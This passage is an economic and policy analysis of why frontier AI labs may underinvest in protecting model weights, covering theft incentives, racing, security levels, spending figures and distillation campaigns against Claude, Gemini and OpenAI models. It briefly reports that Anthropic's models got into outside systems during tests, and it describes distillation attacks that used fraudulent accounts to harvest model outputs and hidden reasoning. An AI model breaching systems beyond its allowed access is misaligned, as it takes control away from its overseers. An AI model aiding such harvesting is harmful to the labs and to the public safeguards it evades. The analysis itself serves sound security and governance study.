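*Hot Take*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises a related puzzle about investors. It says states could almost certainly steal models from any of the three biggest labs. If a theft would wipe out the return on the investment, nobody should put much money into building such models, yet OpenAI had just raised $40 billion when it was written.

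How much the risk of theft matters to an investor depends on how likely a theft is and what share of the lab's value it would destroy. The table gives invented figures for three sets of beliefs, using a stake that would be worth $100 if theft were impossible.

| What the investor believes | Chance of theft | Share of value lost | Stake is worth | Worth paying to halve the chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
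| Theft is likely and ruinous | 80% | 90% | $28 | $36 |
| Theft is unlikely but ruinous | 5% | 90% | $95.50 | $2.25 |
| Theft is likely but does little harm | 80% | 5% | $96 | $2 |

High valuations suggest that investors hold something like the beliefs in the bottom two rows. They may doubt that a theft will happen, perhaps because even a capable state can run only a few top-priority operations, or because they expect the US government to step in. Anthropic has asked the government to help labs defend themselves, including through US intelligence agencies.

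Investors may also think a thief couldn't compete. Someone with stolen weights still needs computers to run the model and customers willing to buy from a thief. The New Republic, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Anthropic has agreed to buy $475 billion of computing capacity over the next decade, and stealing the weights would give a thief none of it. The post on the Effective Altruism Forum raises the similar puzzle of why investors also fund models whose developers give the weights away. Those investors must expect to profit from something other than secrecy. This reasoning is weaker when the thief is a state with its own data centres and a home market closed to American labs.

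Or investors may expect any lead to be short. Axios warned in June 2026 that Anthropic's lead could be fleeting. If rivals will match a model within months, stealing its weights gives a thief an advantage only until then. Research secrets stay valuable longer because a lab can reuse them in its next model, so investors who reason this way should worry more about stolen methods than stolen weights.

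The remaining possibility is that investors haven't looked closely. They would then price the lab as in the second row when the truth might be closer to the first, and an outsider who saw only the valuation couldn't tell whether they had judged correctly. Investors almost certainly know about the general danger from Amodei's public warnings and the prospectus, but they may not know how well a particular lab would withstand a particular attacker.

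Better information would give investors good reason to pay for stronger security if they had badly underestimated what a theft could cost them. It wouldn't change the decision of investors who already believed, correctly, that a theft would cost them little, even if the thief could use the model to do great damage to other people.

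## The case that the shortfall has other causes

Labs could have weak security even if their investors didn't want to see a new model every few months. If a stolen model would mostly hurt people with no stake in the lab, the lab's owners have little to gain from better protection, however long they plan to hold their shares. Competition between labs, a shortage of skilled people and equipment, or researchers' habit of working openly could also weaken security.

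### Harm to people outside the lab

In the earlier hypothetical, impatient managers spend $2 million on security and patient ones spend $5 million, while the best level for society is $11 million. Counting outsiders' losses in all three cases lets us compare the gap between impatient and patient managers with the gap between patient managers and society's best level.

| Lab spends ($ million) | Who would choose this | Lab's expected loss plus spending | Outsiders' expected loss | Total |
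|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Impatient managers | 14 | 36 | 50 |
| 5 | Patient managers who count only the lab's losses | 11 | 18 | 29 |
| 11 | Managers who count everybody's losses | 14 | 9 | 23 |

Impatience opens a smaller gap in spending than external cost does, $3 million compared with $6 million, but closing it lowers the total cost more because the first few million dollars prevent most of the harm. Raising spending from $2 million to $5 million lowers the total cost by $21 million, while raising it from $5 million to $11 million lowers it by only $6 million more.

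The comparison also depends on which cause one removes first. Suppose a law made the lab pay for outsiders' losses but left its managers as impatient as before. A breach costs the lab and outsiders $400 million together, and the managers would count a quarter of that, or $100 million, and spend $5 million. They would also spend $5 million if they became patient but the law did not pass. The two causes are equally strong here only because the example assumes that outsiders' losses make a breach four times as costly and that impatient managers count only a quarter of the cost.

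Both figures are guesses. If outsiders stood to lose $100 million instead of $300 million, the best level of security spending for society would be about $7.5 million, and external costs would create a smaller gap than impatience does. If outsiders stood to lose $800 million, the best level would be $17 million.

Other industries give some reason to take external cost seriously. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND study by Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), compared American security rules in fields such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. Regulators and industry bodies mostly wrote those rules because they thought market forces alone wouldn't produce enough protection. More than 89 million Americans live or work within two miles of a high-risk chemical site, and the company that owns a site wouldn't bear most of the harm from an attack on it. Hospitals needed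 rules to protect patient records, even though many American hospitals are non-profits with no shareholders.

These cases show that firms can neglect security even when they don't have to impress investors with new products. They don't show how much the firms neglected it, because Mitch and colleagues found little public data on how secure the regulated firms were.

The harm a stolen AI model could do is also hard to estimate. Mitch and colleagues point out that there is little precedent for a security lapse at an AI company causing serious damage to society, whereas nuclear regulators know what a radioactive release can do. If stolen models would do little harm, the best level of security for society is close to the best level for the lab. But the view that they would do little harm became harder to defend in April 2026, when Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from public release after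 the model found what CNAS calls a dangerous number of unknown software flaws.

### A race with no investors in it

Two labs owned outright by their founders could still race each other. Suppose they compete for a market worth $100 million in profit. Strong security costs a lab $10 million and prevents $20 million in expected losses from theft, but it also delays launches. A lab that skips it gives up a net $10 million but takes $20 million in profit from a more careful rival.

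| | Lab B has strong security | Lab B has weak security |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A has strong security** | A makes 40, B makes 40 | A makes 20, B makes 50 |
| **Lab A has weak security** | A makes 50, B makes 20 | A makes 30, B makes 30 |

Each lab makes $10 million more with weak security, whatever the other does. Both therefore choose weak security and make $30 million each, although they would have made $40 million each if both had chosen strong security. The result depends on how much the delay costs. If an earlier launch won only $5 million from a rival, both labs would choose strong security.

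The race should therefore weaken security most where security is slowest and most expensive to build. In his talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Jeffrey Ladish guessed that SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's budget. He called this a "tragedy of the commons", because a lab that paid for it would fall behind labs that didn't. Multifactor login and staff training cost far less, so a lab that lacks them can't easily blame the race.

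Rivalry with China gives labs reasons for both less security and more. CNAS warns that the wish to stay ahead could lead American developers to neglect the risks of their models. Mitch and colleagues add that strict American security rules could help Chinese competitors that don't face similar ones. But a lab that hurries to beat China loses its lead if Chinese spies then steal its weights. A government that cared only about the lead would probably want more security than the labs choose. A lab might not, because it notices every week of delay but may never find out about a theft, and because most of the harm from losing the national lead falls on other people.

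There is some evidence that labs watch each other when they decide how careful to be. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which a panel of seven experts grades AI companies, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models approach dangerous limits. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Fear of losing a funding round can't easily explain why Google DeepMind and Meta did this too.

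These promises were about pausing development, so a lab could drop them and still guard its weights well. But the retreat from them suggests that voluntary restraint is fragile when rivals may not share it. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that governments haven't yet put a lasting alternative in place.

### What money can't buy quickly

A lab with a patient owner and a huge budget would still struggle to reach the top of RAND's security scale. It would need people who are hard to find, equipment that isn't ready, and information that only governments have.

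Ladish saw the shortage of people firsthand at Anthropic, where in 2022 he was one of two people on the security team, both part-time. By February 2024 the team had grown to a few dozen, so a lab can build a security team in a couple of years if it wants one. But Ladish thought that many of the world's best security engineers already worked for companies such as Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. When one of these companies outbids another for an engineer, the industry as a whole is no safer. Hiring laws also limit how closely employers can investigate applicants, which makes it harder to keep spies out.

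Some of the equipment needs more engineering before labs can use it. A hardware security module is a device built to protect secrets even when an attacker controls the computer around it. Modern phones contain small chips that do a similar job, but nobody has scaled the technology to hold the weights of a frontier model. Confidential computing, which isolates data while a chip processes it, exists in newer AI chips, but when Mitch and colleagues wrote in 2025, no one had used it at the scale needed to train and run the largest models.

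Even where the technology exists, there may be no agreed way to use it. The same researchers compared 126 of the measures that RAND lists for SL2 to SL4 with five sets of existing security standards, and found that several of the measures had no detailed standard. Buildings and supply contracts also take time. The first version of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* concentrates on work that a lab has to plan years ahead, such as building facilities and buying hardware.

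A lab also needs to know who is trying to break in and how hard they are trying. Intelligence agencies know more about foreign spying than any company does, but lab staff need security clearances and secure rooms to read classified reports. Google already handles classified material, while newer labs may not be set up for it. One industry expert told Mitch and colleagues that the government shares too much technical detail, which firms can often get themselves, and too few broad assessments that would help executives decide how much protection to buy.

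Testing has a similar limit. A lab can pay professional hackers to attack it, but as Ladish points out, they can't legally do everything a hostile state would, such as planting a spy among its staff. A lab may therefore be unable to find out whether it has reached SL5, however much it spends.

If these limits are what hold a lab back, it may not be underinvesting. If another million dollars would buy almost no protection until a new chip is ready, not spending it yet is sensible for both the lab and society. This excuse doesn't apply to measures that any competent firm can buy today, and it gets weaker with time. A lab that knew in 2024 that it would need an isolated data centre by 2029 could have started planning one. If it didn't, its managers probably put off an expense whose benefit was years away, and investor pressure could be one reason they did.

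### The habits of a research lab

AI research developed in universities, where people publish their methods and help with each other's projects. Many of those habits suit a company that wants ideas to spread quickly among its staff. A researcher who can copy a model to a convenient machine might test an idea the same afternoon. Under strict controls, she may have to ask permission or use software that shows her only part of what the model is doing.

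Some of this openness is hard to avoid. RAND explains that many people need to know how a model is built, including those looking for ways to improve it or make it cheaper to run. Few of them need to read the full weights, so a lab could restrict access to the weights without stopping most research. Its decision depends partly on whether managers are willing to annoy researchers whom rivals would gladly hire. Ladish says more broadly that AI companies, unlike the Manhattan Project, weren't set up to keep secrets from foreign states.

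A lab's openness can weaken its security even without any pressure to sell, as happened with Meta's first Llama model. Meta gave the weights to selected outside researchers in early 2023, and within days someone had posted them publicly online. Meta later gave away the weights of its next Llama models, so it may not have considered the leak much of a loss.

Llama is only one case of sharing with outsiders. Labs rarely say how many of their own employees can copy the weights of their best models, so it is hard to tell how much research habits still affect security at companies that now employ thousands of people.

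### Comparing labs by who pays for them

Labs that depend on outside investors should be less secure than labs funded by a parent company's profits if investor pressure is the main problem, and about as secure if other causes matter more. Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic with Google DeepMind and Meta, which can fund AI research from advertising, would be a natural test.

The best-known independent ratings come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*. The table gives overall scores from the summer 2025 and summer 2026 editions, on a scale where 4.0 is an A and zero is an F.

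| Company | Who has mainly paid for its AI work | Summer 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Outside investors | 2.64 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | Outside investors | 2.10 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | Parent company | 1.76 | 2.01 |
| Meta | Its own profits | 1.06 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | Outside investors | 0.62 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | Parent company | not rated | 0.87 |
| xAI | Outside investors, later SpaceX | 1.23 | 0.65 |
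| DeepSeek | The hedge fund it grew out of | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Outside investors | not rated | 0.33 |

In 2026 the five companies that relied on outside investors averaged 1.36, and the other four averaged 1.17. Counting xAI as part of SpaceX widens the difference in favour of the investor-funded companies. The difference means little with so few companies, especially as investor-funded companies came both first and last. But if investors were the main cause of careless behaviour, one would expect the investor-funded companies to have the lower average.

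The scores measure AI safety in general, including tests for dangerous abilities, protection for whistleblowers and military use. The Future of Life Institute says it can't assess what companies invest in cybersecurity to protect their weights, because they rarely disclose it. A lab could therefore earn a good grade even if its weights were easy to steal.

One of the companies' weaknesses in the ratings does bear on security, because SL4 requires a security team that can resist the rest of the company. The 2026 index recommends that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to overrule its safety advisers, and finds it unclear who at Google DeepMind could stop a launch without the executives' agreement. The winter edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) found it unclear who at Meta had the authority to decide. If safety staff at these companies can't stop a launch, security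 staff may not be able to either, even though only OpenAI depends on outside investors.

Whether a company has published promises doesn't depend closely on how it is funded either. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, as well as Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere, among the companies with frameworks for managing severe risks.

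Estimates of actual security are much vaguer. Ladish guessed in early 2024 that most labs were between SL2 and SL3. *Security*, a later talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, puts most leading labs at the end of SL2 and moving towards SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4 and some much further behind. Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety work, judges in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* that companies are much less on track to prevent the theft of weights than to stop customers from misusing their models. None of these estimates compares labs by who funds them, which is what matters here.

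Even a proper security rating would be hard to interpret. Google had decades of experience defending its systems before it built large AI models, so a good score might owe more to that experience than to patient investors. Google and Meta also have to worry about their share prices. Meta is perhaps the better test, because Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes and can ignore shareholders who want faster results, so they can't have forced him to neglect security if Meta does so.

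Government agencies have no investors, yet foreign spies have repeatedly stolen their data. Ladish describes how Chinese hackers took 22 million records from the US Office of Personnel Management, which held deeply personal information about applicants for security clearances. Attackers have also got into the FBI and the National Security Agency. These thefts show that long-term funding and a strong motive to keep secrets don't guarantee security. They don't show that the agencies spent too little, because they faced some of the best-equipped attackers in the world. An AI lab facing weaker attackers might protect its secrets better than these agencies did, even if it were less careful.

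Universities would be another useful comparison, because they have no shareholders and a strong tradition of openness. But they seldom train models that a foreign state would try hard to steal, and no one seems to have rated how well they protect the models they have.

### Whose money are the labs racing for?

Defenders of the investor explanation can reply that labs compete partly for investors' money. In the two-lab example, the careful lab loses $20 million of profit to its rival, perhaps because customers switch to whichever product arrives first. Or investors may back the lab that launched first, which then builds a bigger data centre and trains a better model. A lab that wants to be first in order to raise money is under investor pressure, even if its managers talk only about the competition.

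We could distinguish investor pressure from competition for customers by looking at labs that have raised enough money to last several years. A lab should then slow down if it was hurrying to please investors, but not if it was hurrying to keep its customers. The timing of shorter security reviews could also help identify the cause. Reviews should get shorter in the months before a funding round if investors are responsible, and when a rival is about to launch if competitors are.

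Launch dates and most large funding rounds are public, but labs don't publish how long their security reviews take. Launches and funding rounds also tend to happen close together, because a lab gets a better price for its shares just after an impressive launch. An outsider who saw a shortened review probably couldn't tell whether the launch or the funding round had caused it.

The retreat of Google DeepMind and Meta from their promises suggests that competition can weaken a lab's restraint even when the lab doesn't need investors' money. This is much weaker evidence about OpenAI, which has to win customers and raise money at the same time. Some labs have asked the government for common security standards, but that doesn't help much to distinguish competition from investor pressure. A lab would want rules that slowed everyone equally whether it feared its rivals or feared looking slow to investors.

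## How much labs spend on security, and against what need

A lab's prospectus is the obvious place to look for its security budget, and Anthropic published one in October 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) lists the company's three main costs as running Claude for customers, research and development, and sales and marketing. Security isn't one of them, so Anthropic probably pays for it under several headings.

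Labs spend far more on computing power (usually called compute) than on anything else. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier, according to The Indian Express (2026). Financial Express (2026) reports that this spending rose by $14.4 billion, or 329%, over the first nine months, which implies a total of about $18.8 billion. At the end of September, Anthropic had about 5,300 employees and had committed to about $895 billion of future spending, nearly all of it on compute.

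A shortage of cash can't explain weak security at Anthropic in late 2026, though it might at an earlier date. Mowshowitz notes that the company had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion. The cash it held is only about 15% of what it has committed to spend, so it depends on fast revenue growth or more fundraising. But a security team costs very little compared with either its cash or its commitments.

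Safety's share of a lab's compute is a poor measure of its security spending. During a sample week in July, Anthropic gave safety 6% of the compute it used for AI research and development, and 12% of the compute for research done by AI, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* (2026). Safety here includes research on how models behave, and much security work uses hardly any compute.

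### How many people work on it

In an earlier version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it will manage catastrophic risks, Anthropic forecast that its ASL-3 security standard would occupy roughly 5–10% of employees, counting "security-adjacent" work. ASL-3 is the third step on the company's scale of AI Safety Levels. At Anthropic's size in September 2026, 5–10% would be 265 to 530 people. The forecast was not a promise to hire, and it predates the company's February 2026 rewrite of the policy.

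Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. The push began in early April, and most teams had finished by early summer. Anthropic disclosed it on 31 August, after its models had got into outside systems during tests. The company's headcount grew by about 170% in the year to September, so it probably had between 2,000 and 5,300 employees that spring, and the 150 engineers would be 3% to 8% of its staff. The count combines all three kinds of work but leaves out the permanent security team and the researchers who left model training to help.

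Anthropic made its security push because its security team had concluded that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. The company's Mythos model was good enough to attract well-resourced attackers, staff were running AI agents on a scale that the old monitoring couldn't handle, and the company kept adding new infrastructure. So by spring 2026 Anthropic thought its own security was inadequate.

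The engineers reduced the number of accounts with standing access to weights or customer data, set computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default, and retired old shared services. Some of this work resembles the maintenance that finance executives told Graham and colleagues they would postpone to meet an earnings target.

However, the timing doesn't fit a simple account in which investor pressure leads labs to underinvest in security. Product teams stopped developing most new features in the same months that Anthropic was preparing to list. It submitted a confidential draft of its prospectus on 1 June, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026). A company that cared only about demonstrations would have kept developing features. The pause didn't obviously hurt revenue, which rose from about $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $11.6 billion in the second.

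This could still be consistent with investor pressure. Investors may care more about new models than new features, and a theft just before the listing would have been very expensive. The neglect that made the push necessary also came earlier, when Anthropic had less money and a greater need to impress investors. But managers moved engineers from visible to invisible work while investors were watching.

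OECD's *Anthropic Hires AI Safety Experts to Prevent Catastrophic Misuse* (2026), a machine-written summary, reports that Anthropic was hiring 32 safety and security specialists in July 2026. Their job is to stop customers from using Claude for weapons, cybercrime or fraud. This is safety work, so the figure doesn't measure security hiring.

Other labs rarely disclose their security spending either, so only their total costs can give a sense of scale. The newsletter capefearadvisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, cites Ed Zitron's report that OpenAI's costs were $34 billion in 2025, with close to half going to Microsoft. Even a precise company-wide security budget for Google or Meta would be hard to use, because much of it presumably protects Gmail, Facebook and other products unrelated to model weights. A company-wide figure for xAI would be similarly hard to use, because xAI is now part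 of SpaceX, which also has a rocket business to protect.

### Why the usual ratios mislead

Companies often measure their security spending relative to their IT budget, revenue or staff, and compare the ratio with that of similar firms. This makes some sense for a bank or a retailer, which buys computers to support its business, so its IT budget roughly indicates how many machines and programs it must defend. A lab's compute is more like factory equipment. Doubling the number of identical chips in a guarded data centre doubles the compute bill, but probably doesn't double the number of people needed to defend them.

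Suppose Anthropic kept a tenth of its staff on security throughout the past year and each security employee cost $1 million a year. Both figures are invented. The table combines these assumptions with Anthropic's reported headcount growth, revenue per employee and compute costs.

| | September 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All employees | about 1,960 | about 5,300 |
| Security staff (one tenth) | 196 | 530 |
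| Their yearly cost | $196 million | $530 million |
| As a share of the past year's revenue | 7.1% | 1.5% |
| As a share of compute costs, at the January–September rate | 3.4% | 2.1% |

Anthropic's security team nearly triples, but its cost falls from 7.1% of revenue to 1.5%. Someone who saw only those percentages would think Anthropic had cut security sharply.

If Anthropic treated its compute bill as an IT budget and spent a tenth of it on security, as an ordinary firm might, it would spend about $2.5 billion a year. At $1 million a person, that would pay for 2,500 people, equal to nearly half the company's staff. This budget could be far more than the lab needs to stop ordinary criminals and still too little to stop the most capable states.

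Renting compute makes the ratios still harder to interpret. A lab that rents from Amazon or Google pays for data-centre guards as part of its rent, so it would report less security spending than a lab that owns its buildings and pays for the same protection directly.

Renting compute also adds security work. Anthropic has large deals with Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Nscale, Lambda and SpaceXAI, the last of which develops rival models. Wherever those companies run Claude, Anthropic has to account for risks from their staff and buildings. Spending more on compute can therefore mean more to defend, but that depends more on how many sites hold the model weights than on how many chips each site has.

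### Which levels the labs claim

Because spending is a poor guide to security, it may be better to ask which attackers a lab can stop. Anthropic says it protects its most powerful models with ASL-3 measures. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety and security goals, Anthropic hopes these measures leave its weights "highly protected against most attackers' attempts" at theft, but adds that it can't guarantee any particular level of effectiveness against future attackers. "Most attackers" is less precise than RAND's categories. It would include the hobbyists and opportunists of SL1 and SL2, and perhaps the crime syndicates of SL3, but this isn't a claim to have reached SL3.

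Anthropic says on its website that it protects its models with two-party controls, multifactor login and checks on each user's access. NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models* adds that the company planned to search its offices for hidden surveillance devices. A company worried only about ordinary criminals would be unlikely to do that, so Anthropic is at least trying to make spying harder.

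People disagree about whether Anthropic's ASL-3 promise covers people at the cloud companies that host Claude. A senior executive at one of these companies might be able to get a copy of the weights, and Anthropic can't vet or supervise that person as it does its own staff. If ASL-3 is supposed to stop such a person, Anthropic may already be breaking its promise. The counterargument is that the cloud company's technical controls could block the theft even if an executive wanted it, and that a critic should name the specific attack that would get past them. Outsiders can't easily settle this because the details they would need would also help a thief.

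Anthropic's promises above ASL-3 have become weaker. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), explains that when the company dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, it also turned some protections, including RAND's SL4, into recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic argues that some commitments only make sense if other companies match them, since otherwise it might fall behind, which it thinks would be bad for safety. A lab that feared its investors might make the same argument. GovAI stresses that Anthropic didn't lower any protection it already had.

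The rough estimates mentioned earlier put most of the other leading labs between SL2 and SL3. Anthropic's push in 2026 and its rivals' efforts since then may have made those estimates out of date.

### What SL4 and SL5 would cost

Ladish guesses that SL5 would take about a third of a lab's budget, which for Anthropic would be roughly $15 billion a year. In the first nine months of 2026, the company had revenue of $33.2 billion and an operating loss of about $1.3 billion, so its operating expenses were about $34.5 billion, a third of which is $11.5 billion. The hypothetical team of 530, by comparison, would cost $0.5 billion.

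Ladish's guess of a third dates from February 2024, when labs were much smaller, and it may not hold for larger ones. If most of the money would go on isolated buildings, special hardware and guards, the share should fall as a lab grows. But if most of the cost comes from researchers working more slowly, that cost would grow with the lab, and a third might still be about right. The guess covers only SL5, and SL4 should be cheaper because it requires isolated storage but not a completely isolated network.

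Slowing research even modestly could cost a lab more than employing a large security team. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic used at least $5.9 billion of compute for training, research and internal work in the first half of 2026. If tighter security left a tenth of it idle, the lab would waste about $590 million in six months. The 530 security staff would cost $265 million over the same period. Anthropic has more customer demand than it can meet, so it could recover some of the money by using the idle chips to serve customers, but it would still lose the research time, which it may care about more.

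Anthropic has started to measure this loss. It built extreme-security prototypes of its main research systems and runs real workloads on them to see how much slower the work gets. In May 2026 it said early discussions had left it sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years, which is when it thinks very powerful AI may arrive. By October it had listed the controls it would need and begun putting them in place, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon.

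The project also shows that security work can compete with other security work. Anthropic moved the first deadline from May to September 2026 so that the same people could help with its general hardening, which it thought would do more for safety in the near term. It also put off matching physical protections in favour of other work. If the company was right about the near-term benefit, a patient owner would have made the same choice. Even so, more urgent work delayed progress towards the highest level of security, and the general hardening itself has a target date of July 2027. Anthropic thinks it plausible that its systems could do the work of large teams of top researchers as soon as early 2027. It expects to have met most of its goals by then, but has little room for delay.

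Labs sometimes accept delays to improve security. Anthropic, for instance, delayed training a new model by more than a month to improve its protection against theft. A delay like that wouldn't show up in any security budget.

### Are the weights worth that much protection?

A lab might reasonably spend less on guarding its weights if they were becoming less valuable to thieves. The philosopher Toby Ord explains how this could happen. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, distinguishes the compute that trains a model from the compute that runs it, called inference. Labs have found that a model often gives better answers when it uses more inference on each question. He considers a scenario in which training stays at about the scale of GPT-4, while labs use 100 times as much inference for each task:

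1. A thief who steals the weights saves only the cost of training such a model.
2. That cost falls about fourfold each year, because chips and training methods improve. If it was $78 million to begin with, as reported for GPT-4, it would be about $20 million after a year and $5 million after two.
3. The thief must still pay for inference. To use the model on anything like the scale that leading labs do, the thief would pay far more for inference than the original training cost.

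So the weights lose value even as the system built on them improves. This argument depends on labs using the extra inference to answer customers. Ord also considers labs using it to train better models, for example by letting a model think for a long time and then training a new model to give the same answers straight away. He calls the effects more ambiguous. Training this way seems likely to make weights more valuable, because they would contain the results of that expensive computation.

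Anthropic's accounts fit this second case better. Serving customers took at most 27% of its compute in the first half of 2026, down from 44% a year earlier, while training, research and internal use took at least 66%. The accounts don't separate training from internal use, so this evidence isn't conclusive. But a company that uses most of its compute to make and study models probably has weights that attackers would want to steal.

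Ord's argument also applies best to thieves who want to run a rival business. A criminal who wants help breaking into one company's network needs only a little inference, and a state may have its own data centres. The high cost of running a model would therefore reduce the lab's loss of customers after a theft more than it would reduce the harm to everyone else.

The hypothetical lab from the Gordon-Loeb example should spend $5 million on security if a breach would cost it $100 million. If expensive inference cut that loss to $25 million, it should spend $2 million. Its impatient managers spent the same amount when they counted only a quarter of the $100 million loss. An outsider who knew the lab's exact security budget therefore couldn't tell whether its managers were neglecting security or had correctly decided that protecting the weights wasn't worth more.

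### Which yardsticks these figures can test

Outsiders can only begin to judge a lab's security against the lab's own promises, and even then they depend heavily on the lab. Anthropic aims to complete a "strong majority" of its list of security improvements by July 2027, and will itself announce whether it has. The public roadmap leaves out some details to avoid helping attackers. All full-time employees, the board and the trust that elects most of the directors get the complete version, so they could tell if the company fell short without saying so. Because SL4 is now a recommendation, Anthropic would not break a promise by staying below it.

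Testing whether a lab spends what is best for itself requires knowing its spending, how much each dollar reduces the chance of a breach, and how much a breach would cost it. The published figures don't include these. The closest evidence is that Anthropic's security team concluded in spring 2026 that defences were falling behind. Earlier underinvestment could explain this, but Mythos also made the company a more attractive target quite suddenly, and a lab that had spent the right amount in 2025 could have fallen short a few months later. The speed of Anthropic's response counts in its favour, though it would count for more if the company hadn't overlooked the test environments that later caused the summer's incidents.

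The best level of security for society is even harder to estimate, because it depends on the harm that a stolen model would do to outsiders, which no lab's accounts include. Anthropic recommends the SL4 level of protection for the whole industry but won't promise to reach it alone, so it seems to believe that society needs more security than it is in the company's own interest to buy.

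## How showing a model can expose it

A launch can give a lab much more to defend even if its security budget stays the same. Customers start querying the model, partners and suppliers get early access, and the staff who prepare the announcement handle information the lab still wants to keep secret. If these exposures are unavoidable, investors who ask for demonstrations are also asking for weaker security, whether they know it or not. But the launch is a poor excuse for any exposure that a careful lab could have avoided.

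A lab can impress investors with a benchmark score or a private presentation, without giving rivals the access to the model that a public launch would. Labs open their models to the public mainly because customers pay to use them.

### What rivals learn from a public model

Anyone with a customer's access to a model's answers can distil it without breaking in. In February 2026, OpenAI told a congressional committee that the Chinese lab DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American labs' work this way, according to a memo described in the Taipei Times (2026). That month, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a campaign to copy the reasoning of Google's Gemini model. Google says it recognised the campaign in real time. It didn't name a culprit, but it attributes such attempts to companies and researchers worldwide.

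Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers. It attributed over 13 million of the 16 million exchanges to MiniMax. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A launch can therefore give rivals better training material almost immediately.

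The companies made larger claims later in the year. Anthropic accused Alibaba twice. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* gives the first count, and ThePrint reported the second. In September, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an attempt to extract its models' hidden reasoning. OpenAI traced part of it to people linked to Moonshot. The Hindustan Times' *Chinese AI giants DeepSeek, Moonshot used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* gives the numbers for that campaign.

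| Claim | Accounts or users | Exchanges or requests |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic on DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax (February 2026) | about 24,000 | over 16 million |
| Google on one campaign, nobody named (February 2026) | not stated | over 100,000 |
| Anthropic on Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June 2026 | over 25,000 | 28.8 million |
| Anthropic on Alibaba, May to July 2026 | over 3,500 at the peak | over 151 million |
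| OpenAI on a campaign partly linked to Moonshot, July 2026 | over 15,000 | 16,000 on the two busiest days |

The two Alibaba counts overlap, so they shouldn't be added. The first averages about 640,000 exchanges a day and the second about 1.6 million. At the peak of nearly 3 million a day, each account made roughly 850 exchanges, more than an ordinary user could type.

None of these figures measures how much the accused labs' models improved. The requests OpenAI reported were attempts, "not necessarily successful", according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. The American labs also have not published the server logs or account records that would let outsiders check their claims, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*.

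The labs making the accusations also have something to gain. Anthropic used its February findings to argue for export controls on advanced chips, and a lab that complains of being copied also suggests to investors that its model is worth copying. The NSA, the FBI and CISA backed the labs in a September advisory on six Chinese companies, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. Their support makes the accusations more credible, though the American government is itself a party to the dispute.

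Moonshot denied in July that it had made its Kimi K3 model by distillation. China's commerce ministry replied to the American government's accusations in a statement translated in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. It said the charges lacked evidence, Chinese models appear too soon after American ones to have been copied from them, and many American companies distil Chinese models too. CSET notes that the ministry rejects the charge while arguing that the practice is widespread in both countries.

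According to Anthropic, MiniMax already had a campaign running and only had to redirect it, rather than organise one after a rival's launch. That weakens the ministry's point about timing. But training a model on the answers still takes time, so a very short gap would limit how much the copying could have contributed.

Some of this exposure is unavoidable when a lab sells access, because it can't ensure that no customer keeps the model's answers for training. The lab can more easily limit how much rivals collect. Anthropic said early evidence showed that its newer safeguards had cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90% to 99%, and that it often banned accounts within two hours of a campaign starting. If those figures are right, better defences could have prevented most of the earlier harvesting, although Anthropic may not have known how to build them before it had studied the campaigns.

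Unnamed sources told The Information that Anthropic's tighter defences then pushed DeepSeek and Moonshot towards OpenAI, where protection was looser. The labs involved hadn't confirmed this. If it is true, a lab gains by being harder to copy than its rivals, even when total copying falls by less than that lab's figures suggest.

Distillation also hurts investors directly. According to Semafor's *US says China's Moonshot stole from Anthropic* (2026), Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggered a sell-off in American technology shares, and the White House alleged that Moonshot had used Anthropic's Fable model to create it. Investors who lose money when a cheap rival catches up have reason to want labs to prevent distillation, so investor pressure could plausibly lead to more spending in this area of security.

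### Partners and suppliers

A lab can avoid a public launch by showing its model to a few chosen organisations, but the model's security then depends on those organisations and on the lab's own suppliers. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and offered it to around 50 organisations, many of them makers of widely used software. Suppose, using a made-up figure, that each independently had a 1% chance of letting an outsider use the model. The chance that at least one did so would be 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%, so small risks add up quickly when a lab shares a model.

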